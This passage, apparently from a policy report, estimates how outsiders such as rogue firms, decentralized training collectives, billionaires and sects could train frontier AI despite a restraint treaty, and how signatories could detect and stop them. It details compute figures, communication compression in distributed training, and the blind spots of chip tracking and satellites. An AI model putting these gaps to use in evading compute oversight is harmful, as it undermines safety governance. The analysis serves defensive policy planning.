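If the owner of the chips cooperates with signatories, the firm loses access to them the same day. If signatories give 90 days' notice, as under the American rule, the firm can perform 1.4 × 10^26 operations before losing access, enough for one training run on the scale of the best models of 2026. In the nearly seven months between the accusation against Moonshot and the deadline, it could perform about 3.2 × 10^26. Notice periods under a restraint agreement should therefore last only days.

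If the owner refuses to cooperate, signatories can still cut the firm off from new chips, foreign customers and banks. At $3 per chip-hour, nearly twice Tencent's rate because the owner is taking a risk, the firm pays $1.3 billion a year in rent. If staff and other costs add $300 million a year, an invented figure, $1 billion in savings would last seven and a half months. The savings would last 15 months if customers in non-member states covered half the firm's costs. In either case, the firm would run out of money while most of the chips still worked.

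Tadepalli's equation roughly estimates how far the firm could get. The table uses the same assumptions as the one for holdout states, and only the firms using an open model start three months behind.

| Firm with 50,000 H100-equivalents | Researchers, compared with a leading company | Pace | Line 24 months away | Line 6 months away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New firm using an open model | One-tenth | 0.07 | 31 years | 10 years |
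| Established firm using an open model | One-third | 0.14 | 16 years | 5 years |
| Leading company that moved with its staff and weights | Equal | 0.26 | 8 years | 2 years |

After a cut-off, the established firm would make about as much progress as the leaders make in a month, and then its savings would run out. It could become a serious misuse risk in that time, but it would probably not cross the loss-of-control line unless a government or a very rich backer funded it.

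The leading company that moved is much more dangerous. It would need about two years to reach the nearer line, paying about $2.5 billion in rent over that time, a quarter of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in three months of 2026. If it raised the money before it left, it might not need another customer or investor. Signatories would have about that long to get the owner of the chips, or the host government, to switch them off.

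## Estimating open collectives and decentralized training

Signatories can stop a firm that trains on rented chips by getting the chips' owner to cut it off. They can't stop an open collective by pressing one owner, because its computers belong to many, including volunteers with one graphics card at home. Collectives are already good at improving models that others have published, which takes little compute. Training a new model from scratch takes a great deal, and the new models collectives have trained are still far behind the frontier. That gap matters less if frontier models stop improving.

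### Improving published models

Nous Research, a start-up that makes open models, further trained a 36-billion-parameter model published by ByteDance. It used 24 nodes (each a computer or group of computers) in different data centres, connected over the ordinary internet. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that this version did better on tests than a copy trained in one place. The nodes processed 144,000 tokens a second, or about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP a day. At that rate they would need 37 days to reach MIRI's limit for further training of older models.

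Reinforcement learning is even easier to distribute across separate machines. Most of the computing goes into generating attempts at tasks, and each node can do that alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing and trains open models, used this method for INTELLECT-2. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, and generating attempts used four times as much compute as updating the model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they say decentralization may not be the reason. Prime Intellect trained the successor, a model of more than 100 billion parameters, in one place, and announced in *INTELLECT-3* that it was releasing the model's weights, training software, data and environments.

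A collective can start from the best open model, which is about three months behind the best publicly available closed model, and add skills or remove safeguards. If it publishes its work, as these groups usually do, every other outsider can use it too.

### The largest runs from scratch

Prime Intellect, Nous, Pluralis and Templar have trained the best-known new models over the internet. Pluralis is a company that wants contributors to own models jointly. Templar is a project that the company Covenant AI ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency for AI work.

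| Group | Run | Date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Nous Research | Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Templar | Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis | Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Anyone with suitable hardware |

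The figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B assume six operations per parameter per token. All four runs are below MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, though each would have needed the inspectors' approval.

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 67% on a broad test of knowledge, against 66% for Llama 2 70B. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024. The computing used to train it would cost about $1.1 million in an ordinary data centre, at $3 per chip-hour.

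Announcements in this field tend to emphasize parameter counts, which can make a run sound much larger than it was. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a 100-billion-parameter model, but the run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, and it used about 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B. *Bittensor This Week* (Victor) reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on only four nodes. An assessor should also ask for the number of tokens.

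### How developers got around slow connections

In the simplest kind of decentralized training, every node holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the nodes average the changes they have calculated, so that their copies stay identical. Each node has to send one number for every parameter in the model. Inside a data centre, high-speed cables carry these changes almost instantly. Epoch AI calculates that over a home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 8 days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

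Developers reduced this burden by exchanging changes less often and compressing them. In the Covenant-72B run, each node trained alone for 30 steps and then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each. It saved the remainder to add to later rounds. Lidin and colleagues put the compression at more than 146-fold. Together with the less frequent exchanges, this cut traffic about 4,400-fold. The nodes trained for 20 minutes at a time and then communicated for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time training.

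Even when the chips stay busy, some of their work is wasted. While the nodes work alone, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging them afterwards loses some of the progress. Epoch AI notes that with an early version of this method, going from one node to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If efficiency keeps falling at the same rate, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result. With 10,000 H100-equivalents spread over 560 nodes, training would need about 3.4 times as much compute, and a 10^26 FLOP run would take three years instead of 11 months. Newer methods may lose less, but nobody has tried them on that many nodes.

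Each node also needs enough memory for the whole model. Templar therefore required at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips per participant, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent. Eight B200s are roughly 18 H100-equivalents, just over MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

Pluralis avoids this by splitting the model into stages. Each participant holds one stage, processes the data and passes the result on, compressed about a hundredfold. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run with 330 contributed nodes, mostly high-end consumer graphics cards, of which about 60 were connected at any time. The whole pool, including the company's own machines, had the rated power of about 40 H100s and was 63% as efficient as an H100 cluster. The run's learning curve closely followed that of a conventional run with the same compression. The comparison therefore shows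 that using unreliable home computers did little harm, but it doesn't measure the effect of the compression.

The decentralized training method that has produced the largest model so far needs machines that an agreement would regulate. Another method works on unregulated graphics cards, but its run used about a fifteenth as much compute.

A third approach hardly needs a fast connection. After Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a project called Teutonic replaced Templar with a contest. Participants download the current best model, train it on their own hardware however they like, and submit the result, which becomes the new best model if it predicts text measurably better. In 70 days the contest produced 203 successive winners, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. The best averaged 62% on eleven benchmarks, compared with 58% for Covenant-72B, which has about eight times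 as many parameters. The developers do not say whether they checked the training data for test questions. Because participants improve the model one after another, a contest like this can't combine thousands of computers into one large run, but it does let strangers build on each other's work.

### Catching up with a frontier that stands still

Epoch AI's December 2025 review found that the largest decentralized runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. Compute for decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while compute for frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. The review concluded that decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

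The calculation behind such an estimate is short:

years to catch up = ln(gap) / ln(collectives' yearly growth / frontier's yearly growth)

If decentralized training starts exactly 1,000-fold behind the frontier and grows 20-fold a year while the frontier grows 5-fold, it catches up in 5.0 years. Epoch AI's slightly longer figure corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. In both cases, the frontier's own growth accounts for most of the wait. A restraint agreement would end that growth among its members, and with no frontier growth the thousandfold gap would close in 2.3 years.

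An agreement can make decentralized training a problem sooner, even if it does nothing to advance the technique. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who expected governments to keep control because only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train frontier models, even across several sites. That is reassuring as long as the frontier keeps rising. Once an agreement stops it from rising, the amount of hardware needed to reach it stops growing too, and more groups could own enough each year.

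However, 20-fold growth is an unreliable forecast because it is an average over a period that began with tiny experiments. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the largest run grew about eightfold in 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, collectives would never catch a frontier that also grew fivefold a year, but they would close a thousandfold gap with a frozen frontier in 4.3 years. There have been so few large runs that the next one could easily change the estimate.

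The table starts from Covenant-72B in March 2026 and gives the time until a decentralized run reaches various sizes.

| Size of run (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | At 20-fold growth a year | At fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's limit for all training | 3 months | 5 months |
| 10^26 | Parity with the best models of 2026 | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 10^28 | A distant loss-of-control line | 3.3 years | 6.2 years |

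These time estimates are too short to the extent that training on scattered computers is less efficient, and too long to the extent that training methods improve. They also assume that the groups can keep finding more computers.

### Folding@home, Bitcoin and the supply of computers

The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, whose members lend their computers to simulate protein movements for medical research. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. Epoch AI calculates that a network with this capacity could do a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of the compute needed to match 2026 models.

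This could be too high. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, puts the peak at half as much and notes that it was a brief surge in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Kryś and colleagues warn that simulating proteins and training AI are very different kinds of work, so the operations are not interchangeable. Volunteers who lend their computers to help cure a disease may also be unwilling to help break an AI treaty.

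It could also be too low, because the graphics cards are from 2020. Folding@home had about 280,000 of them. The cards in the Pluralis run were rated at about a third of an H100 each, and the stages that volunteers worked on used about 20% of their rated speed. With 280,000 such cards, a network could perform

280,000 × 3.5 × 10^14 × 0.2 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP

in 100 days, which is enough for parity. But Pluralis has never attracted anything like that number. During the 2026 run 612 computers or households asked to join, judging by their internet addresses, and the company turned most of them away because it had capped the run at 60 outside nodes. An earlier run used more than 1,700 consumer cards, according to Pluralis, so matching Folding@home would take a network over 160 times larger. Most volunteers' computers would also fail Pluralis's entry requirements, which include 80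 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

People might contribute more hardware if they were paid than they do as volunteers. Epoch AI values the machines that run Bitcoin at about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Long instead compares electricity use, and takes Bitcoin's average of 17 gigawatts in 2022 as evidence that a collective could outgrow any company. Epoch AI's comparison is better because AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines.

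Mining machines can't train AI models, so Bitcoin shows only how much people will invest in hardware when a network pays them. To match that investment for AI under a restraint agreement, a collective would have to buy $30 billion of chips from suppliers that signatories control, and pay its members in a currency that exchanges in signatory states could not legally list. It probably could not do this while the chip controls remain effective. Controls on AI chips do much less to limit access to graphics cards, which millions of people already own for games. A reasonable limit for a large volunteer effort is therefore between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and an effort would reach that range only if AI inspired as many people to take part as the pandemic did.

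A collective that could not train with more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP would still benefit from better training methods. If these methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, the collective could match today's best models in a year and a half and reach a capability threshold that now requires 10^28 FLOP in 5.7 years. If they cut it only 1.5-fold each year, this would take 4 and 15 years, respectively.

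Reaching the loss-of-control line also takes research, which is awkward to do on chips scattered over the internet. Even a collective with 10,000 H100-equivalents and a tenth of a leading company's researchers would, like the sanctioned state in the earlier table, need decades to get there by its own research. An assessor should worry more about collectives improving open models for misuse and publishing methods that better-equipped outsiders could use.

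### Coordinators and funders

In principle, a collective could run without anyone in charge. Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized, though some developers were trying to build one. The 2026 runs still depended on a few organizations.

One reason is that open membership attracts saboteurs. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, opened a 15-billion-parameter run to anyone in June 2025, and it collapsed almost immediately under heavy load and deliberate attacks. A group that admits strangers has to check what they contribute, and whoever does the checking gains power over the run. In the Pluralis run, a single service called the Authorizer admitted every node, assigned it a stage and issued it a temporary credential. Pluralis could expel anyone by refusing to renew their credential. It also ran 44 of the roughly 105 nodes, including all those for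 the first and last stages. The other nodes were useless without these, so an order to Pluralis to stop would have ended the run.

Templar had validators, programs that tested whether each participant's updates improved the model and decided which ones to use. According to Templar's *checkpoint one*, the validator with the largest financial stake in the network also kept the saved copies of the model that newcomers needed. Participants exchanged updates through the storage service of Cloudflare, an American company. Signatories could have approached Cloudflare, the people who maintained the software, or the operator of that validator.

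The groups also have ordinary investors and customers. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of venture capital in the best-known start-ups by mid-2025. In July 2026 Nous Research was finalizing a funding round of at least $75 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, according to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026). Prime Intellect has more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue. These companies would have as much to lose from sanctions as the firms in the previous section, and an agreement could probably stop their part of the work within weeks.

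The volunteers might carry on without them. Bittensor provided a small test of this on 9 April 2026, when Covenant AI announced that it was leaving the network and accused its co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a system that only pretended to be decentralized. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Bittensor's currency fell 15% before partly recovering. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied Covenant AI's allegation that he could suspend payments to a project.

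The network lost the developer of its largest model, and a replacement project, Teutonic, was running four days later. TAO Daily's *teutonic is live* dates the launch to 13 April and quotes Steeves, who goes by Const online, promising to train a trillion-parameter model. By August the project had delivered a model with 8.6 billion parameters. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* reports that a planned version with 110 billion still had random, untrained weights. Removing the leading developer set the work back without ending it. But Steeves was behind the replacement, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if every organizer had to leave at once.

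Collectives are at least easy to notice while they recruit openly. Pluralis published a live dashboard with the number, status and geographic distribution of its nodes, and Nous and Bittensor keep records on public blockchains. A group could operate in secret, but it would then have trouble finding thousands of strangers to help and would lose much of its computing power.

### Who is responsible when nobody owns the project

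A group with no owner is still subject to the law. US courts can treat people who run a business together without forming a company as partners, each liable for all the group's debts. They can also order an unincorporated group to stop. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO, a trading platform governed by its token holders, and served the papers through the platform's help chat and online forum. Nobody appeared for the defence, and in 2023 a federal court fined the group about $640,000 and ordered its website shut down.

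Such a judgment is useful only if someone can carry it out. Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, consists of programs on a blockchain that nobody can change or delete. A Dutch court sentenced one of its developers to more than five years in prison in 2024, and a New York jury convicted another in 2025, but the programs kept running. American sanctions on the programs also failed, because an appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the government could not treat unchangeable software as someone's property.

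A decentralized training run is more vulnerable to enforcement than Tornado Cash, because it needs many computers for months and slows down whenever their owners leave. Most of those owners would probably live in signatory states. Prosecuting a few of them might frighten off many others, particularly volunteers who earn nothing from taking part. Members in holdout states would have less to fear, but they could have too few people or too little hardware to finish the run alone.

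A limit on what each person computes would miss everyone in an open collective. A contributor whose graphics card took part in the whole Pluralis run would have performed about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, a fortieth of the threshold under which MIRI's draft requires no approval. Signatories would have to forbid knowingly contributing to a run whose total is over the limit, and prosecutors would have to prove that the member knew the total. It would be simpler to hold organizers responsible for the total and make ordinary members liable only if they continue after a public warning.

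These measures work only until training ends. Most collectives then publish the weights, and prosecuting members after that will not get the model back. Pluralis instead designed its system so that no participant holds the full model, and it hopes eventually to make the weights impossible to extract. If that worked, the model would exist only while enough members kept running it, so authorities could still shut it down after training by getting enough of them to leave.

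## Estimating wealthy individuals and fringe groups

An open collective has to attract and keep hundreds of contributors, but a billionaire only has to hire willing people, and a sect only needs obedient followers. An assessor has to look for people and groups with both the motive and the money, since most billionaires have little reason to break a treaty and most groups that want a catastrophe have little money.

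### How Elon Musk bought a place at the frontier

Musk's company xAI is the best-documented case of a rich person starting a frontier developer from nothing. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reported its launch in July 2023. According to Gizmodo, Musk began with 11 colleagues who had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Tesla, on projects including GPT-4.

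About fourteen months later, xAI was running 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee, in a cluster named Colossus. Musk said the whole job took 122 days, in a post that Fortune (2024) quotes.

At MIRI's 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips would cost about $3.1 billion. Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, an article sponsored by the server maker Supermicro, also calls it a multi-billion-dollar cluster. By March 2025 xAI had expanded the site, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its hardware had cost $7 billion. Musk shared the cost with investors, who put $6 billion into xAI in May 2024. This suggests that a famous founder can spend well beyond his own fortune.

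He also needed a lot of cooperation. Nvidia sold him the chips, and Supermicro helped build the cluster. xAI moved into a former Electrolux factory, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, approved more than 100 megawatts of power, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* adds that the first stages ran on off-grid power. The Decoder reports that xAI operated nearly 30 gas turbines near Memphis without permits, that the US Environmental Protection Agency found it in violation of federal law, and that the civil rights organisation NAACP sued. While the suit continued, the company was planning to buy another $2.8 billion worth of turbines.

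The 122 days therefore show how fast a rich person can build when suppliers want the business and the authorities are lenient. Under a restraint agreement, Nvidia and Supermicro would have to refuse the order. Buying 100,000 H100s from smugglers would cost $5 billion at $50,000 a chip, the price one smuggler reportedly charged. That order would equal about 15% of all the chips smugglers are thought to have brought into China up to 2025.

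Staying at the frontier costs far more than getting there. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) shows that SpaceX's AI business, which also includes the social network X, made $12.7 billion of capital investments in 2025 and had $3.2 billion in revenue. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives a loss of $6.4 billion for the year. Very few individuals could pay such bills for long. But if an agreement stopped the frontier from advancing, a newcomer would avoid most of this expense.

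### Two private budgets

A fortune much smaller than Musk's can buy a dangerous amount of hardware. The table uses MIRI's price for the chips alone. The last two columns apply Tadepalli's equation to a developer who starts from an open model three months behind. They use the same invented distances to the danger line as the earlier tables, along with guesses about staff.

| Spent on chips | H100s | Researchers, compared with a leading company | One run of 10^26 FLOP | Line 24 months away | Line 6 months away |
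|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion | 100,000 | One-third | 33 days | 12 years | 4 years |
| $310 million | 10,000 | One-tenth | 11 months | 63 years | 21 years |
| $10 million | 320 | One-hundredth | 28 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 300 years |

The $310 million budget leaves out power and buildings. Epoch AI reports that construction companies charge about $12 million per megawatt, so a new building for the 21 megawatts that 10,000 chips need could add $250 million. A buyer with an old factory and a good grid connection would pay less. Someone worth a few billion dollars could afford to match the best models of 2026, but would fall far short of the loss-of-control line without much better methods or staff who might not join for money.

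The run that would take 28 years on the $10 million budget would take seven weeks if algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year for three years.

The seven-week estimate is a worst case. Efficiency might rise more slowly under an agreement, especially for a group with so few chips, and if it rose 1.5-fold a year, the run would still take more than eight years. The budget doesn't cover electricity, engineers or failed attempts, and the group would have to hide twenty times as many chips as MIRI's draft allows anyone to keep unmonitored. The resulting model would be about as good as the best of 2026, and the group could instead have downloaded an open model that was nearly as good.

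A small group is more likely to spend its money on training a downloaded model further. With 320 chips, it would reach MIRI's limit for such training, 10^23 FLOP, in ten days. The misuse line is therefore the most relevant one for fringe groups.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had the motive and the money. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites Japanese government estimates that put the sect's assets at about $1 billion. Its "ministry" of science and technology reportedly had over 300 members, including skilled scientists, and its spokesman had a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

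On paper, Aum could have bought 10,000 H100s with a third of its assets. It also owned a computer retailer, so a large hardware order would not have looked odd to an investigator. Japanese newspapers reported that the retailer paid a Taiwanese company about $300 million for computers and parts over three years.

The Aum Shinrikyo sect spent only a small part of its wealth on weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says the sect was willing to spend "millions of dollars" on its unconventional weapons programmes, but gives no exact total. Between 1990 and 1993 it tried repeatedly to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo and apparently harmed nobody. In March 1995, however, members released a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, on the Tokyo subway, killing twelve people and causing around six thousand to seek medical attention, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum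 Shinrikyo*.

Bleek thinks the biological programme most likely failed because the sect never obtained a dangerous organism. The man in charge had studied virology but lacked the practical experience the work required, which is hard to get from books. The sect avoided legitimate suppliers for fear of leaving a trail, and in 1990 it dismantled its facilities because it expected a police raid. Its members were also easily distracted, looking into plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and machines for causing earthquakes. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, attributes the failure to the sect's character, arguing that a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent group is unlikely to exercise sound scientific judgement.

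The police did little to cause these failures. In 1993 officers collected samples after neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the sect's buildings, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, some soldiers the sect had recruited warned it of a raid planned for 20 March 1995, and it attacked the subway that day.

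Some of this is reassuring about AI. Training a frontier model also takes practical experience, and a sect that kidnaps its dissidents would have trouble keeping good engineers. Other parts of the case apply less well to AI. A group today can start with a strong model that someone else has trained, whereas Aum had no finished weapon to start from. Software also makes it easier to learn from mistakes, because a developer can test a model every few hours, while Aum sprayed tons of material without knowing whether it worked.

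One strange sect is weak evidence for a general rule, and Bleek attributes its failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. Perhaps the most useful fact about the case is that the sect kept trying after it failed and moved on to a weapon it could make. A similar group interested in AI would probably not insist on building superintelligence if misusing an open model were easier.

### Why someone would go ahead

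Profit is the most common motive and the easiest to influence, since sanctions and lost customers make a forbidden project less profitable. Profit matters less to someone who can afford to lose billions.

Other builders think they are making the world safer. Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and Data Center Frontier reports that he said he founded xAI because he worried about unregulated AI. Scher and colleagues cite his belief that the race to superintelligence would continue without him. An agreement could remove this second reason, but only for people who trust it to hold. Someone who suspects that China or a hidden American project is cheating has the same reason to build as before. A developer who thinks he has solved the safety problem will see even a perfectly enforced ban as a mistake.

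A few people would welcome AI replacing humanity. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's children in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for such a succession rather than resist it. Neither called for breaking a treaty. But the main argument for restraint, that superintelligence might displace humans, would not deter a rich person with this view.

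Apocalyptic belief can develop gradually. Asahara first predicted a catastrophe that his followers would help to avert. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek traces the last step to the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. An assessor who checks a group's beliefs only once could therefore miss a later shift from predicting a catastrophe to trying to cause one.

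### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone able to build a dangerous AI had good intentions, one of them might build it by misjudging its effects. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. Suppose several people could each take some action that affects everybody, and each will take it only if it seems good for the world. Each person's estimate of its value is the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful, most of them will see that, but it will still happen if the most optimistic person thinks it is good.

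If n people are able to act and each independently has a chance p of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In one of the paper's examples, the errors follow a bell curve and the action's true value is one standard deviation below zero. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action beneficial. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. Thomas Austin is a historical example. He imported a dozen or two rabbits from England and released them in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other landowners could have done the same but had not.

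| Able actors | Each has a 0.1% chance | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 41% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Forbes counted about 3,000 billionaires in 2025. If all of them were able to build a dangerous AI and each had one chance in a thousand of trying, the chance that at least one would try would be 95%. If the one in a thousand is a yearly chance, so is the 95%. Chip controls reduce the number who are able, and penalties reduce each one's chance of trying. Better training methods work against the chip controls by lowering the cost of a training run, so that more people can afford one. To get this group's share of the outsider hazard, an assessor must multiply each person's chance of trying by the chance that the attempt would succeed before anyone stopped it.

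The formula also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Potential AI builders read the same research and talk to the same experts, so they will often be right or wrong together. If they always agreed, the chance that somebody acts would be p, however many there were. The true chance is probably between p and the formula's result, but nobody has measured it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests. In a version of their model where the action is as likely to be good as bad, two people should each act only if they estimate its value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. For four people, the threshold rises to 1. A simpler rule is to follow the law or the majority view. A restraint agreement is such a law, but national laws alone would not be enough because some jurisdictions are permissive.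 Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone deferred to their own government, the country with the most favourable view of the action would be the most likely to permit it.

The main objection the paper raises to the proposal is that history seems to favour people who act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to argue that unilateral action has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that a bias towards action helped them. The objection is strong against a general rule of conformity, but much weaker when a single mistake could be irreversible, since later successes would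 not make up for it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The curse concerns people who mean well, but Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* also covers people who don't. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably prevent crimes by small groups, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have very varied motives. Some of them, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

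He illustrates this by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among millions of people, a few would use one, out of hatred, revenge, greed or delusion, or to see what would happen. A technology that does more damage per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to build. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, one success would be enough to threaten civilisation. Crossing the loss-of-control line is more like the second case, so a restraint agreement could fail even if building a dangerous AI remained quite hard.

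Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He has little hope of stopping technological progress in general and puts more weight on much stronger policing and global governance. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković replies that stopping progress in general is unnecessary, because researchers could map how technologies depend on one another and identify the dangerous ones in advance, so that governments could restrict only those. MIRI's draft takes a similar approach by limiting large training runs and certain kinds of research. The approach depends on recognising the danger early enough, and nobody knows how much compute it would take for AI to reach the loss-of-control line.

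Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people, so heavy surveillance could create more of the would-be destroyers it was meant to catch. His main illustration, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, is weak evidence, and Aum's leaders all came from a democracy. Still, an agreement that required intrusive monitoring of ordinary programmers would make enemies, including some with skills useful for breaking it.

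The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He has seen no data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking, and he warns against basing policy on extreme cases. Some evidence of the kind he asks for now exists for AI. The compute needed for a given capability has been falling severalfold a year, and open models have become much better at cyberattacks. These trends show that small groups could do more damage than before, but not that they have done so.

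## Checking whether an outside project would be seen and stopped in time

Signatories don't have to prevent every outsider from starting a dangerous project, as long as they stop each one before it succeeds. A project is containable if

detection time + response time < time to the danger line

Detection time runs from the start of the project until signatories are sure enough to act. Response time runs from then until the work stops, including the time signatories spend arguing about what to do. The time to the danger line is the earlier estimate plus any time the outsider needs to build a site. An assessor has to apply the test to each danger line separately, because an outsider might need only weeks to match today's models but years to cross the loss-of-control line.

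### Watching places that inspectors cannot enter

Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a member must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours. Non-members have no such duty, so members would have to rely on what they can learn without permission. The draft encourages members to help each other watch non-members but doesn't require it.

Chip sales records are the best place to start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that tracking chips through their narrow supply chain is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced the owners of more than three-quarters of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper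 limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The number should be lower under a working agreement. A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Even 10,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 11 months.

Satellites can find large sites in any country. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they work reliably above about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 H100s or about half as many of the less efficient chips at Horinger. The most useful sign is cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has cooling towers or chillers typical of a much larger one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller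 ones, though four is a very small sample. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state were actively hiding it.

Electricity records can help confirm a suspected data centre, because data centres draw nearly constant power day and night and most commercial buildings do not. Cryptocurrency mines and smelters have similar demand, so the records are rarely enough on their own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists infrared images, social media posts and the order books of data-centre equipment suppliers as other possible evidence of a hidden site.

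None of these methods shows what the chips are doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can observe broad features of each other's AI activity, such as investment in computing and power, but cannot reliably learn the details of the computations without cooperation. To learn those details, signatories need spies, intercepted messages or people who leave the project and talk. The treaty draft would offer asylum to those who leave and talk, and to their families.

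| Method | Outsiders it finds best | Outsiders it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | States and firms that buy openly in bulk | Buyers of smuggled chips, states that make their own, owners of gaming cards |
| Satellite images | States building large sites | Small sites, open collectives, and tenants of data centres that look ordinary |
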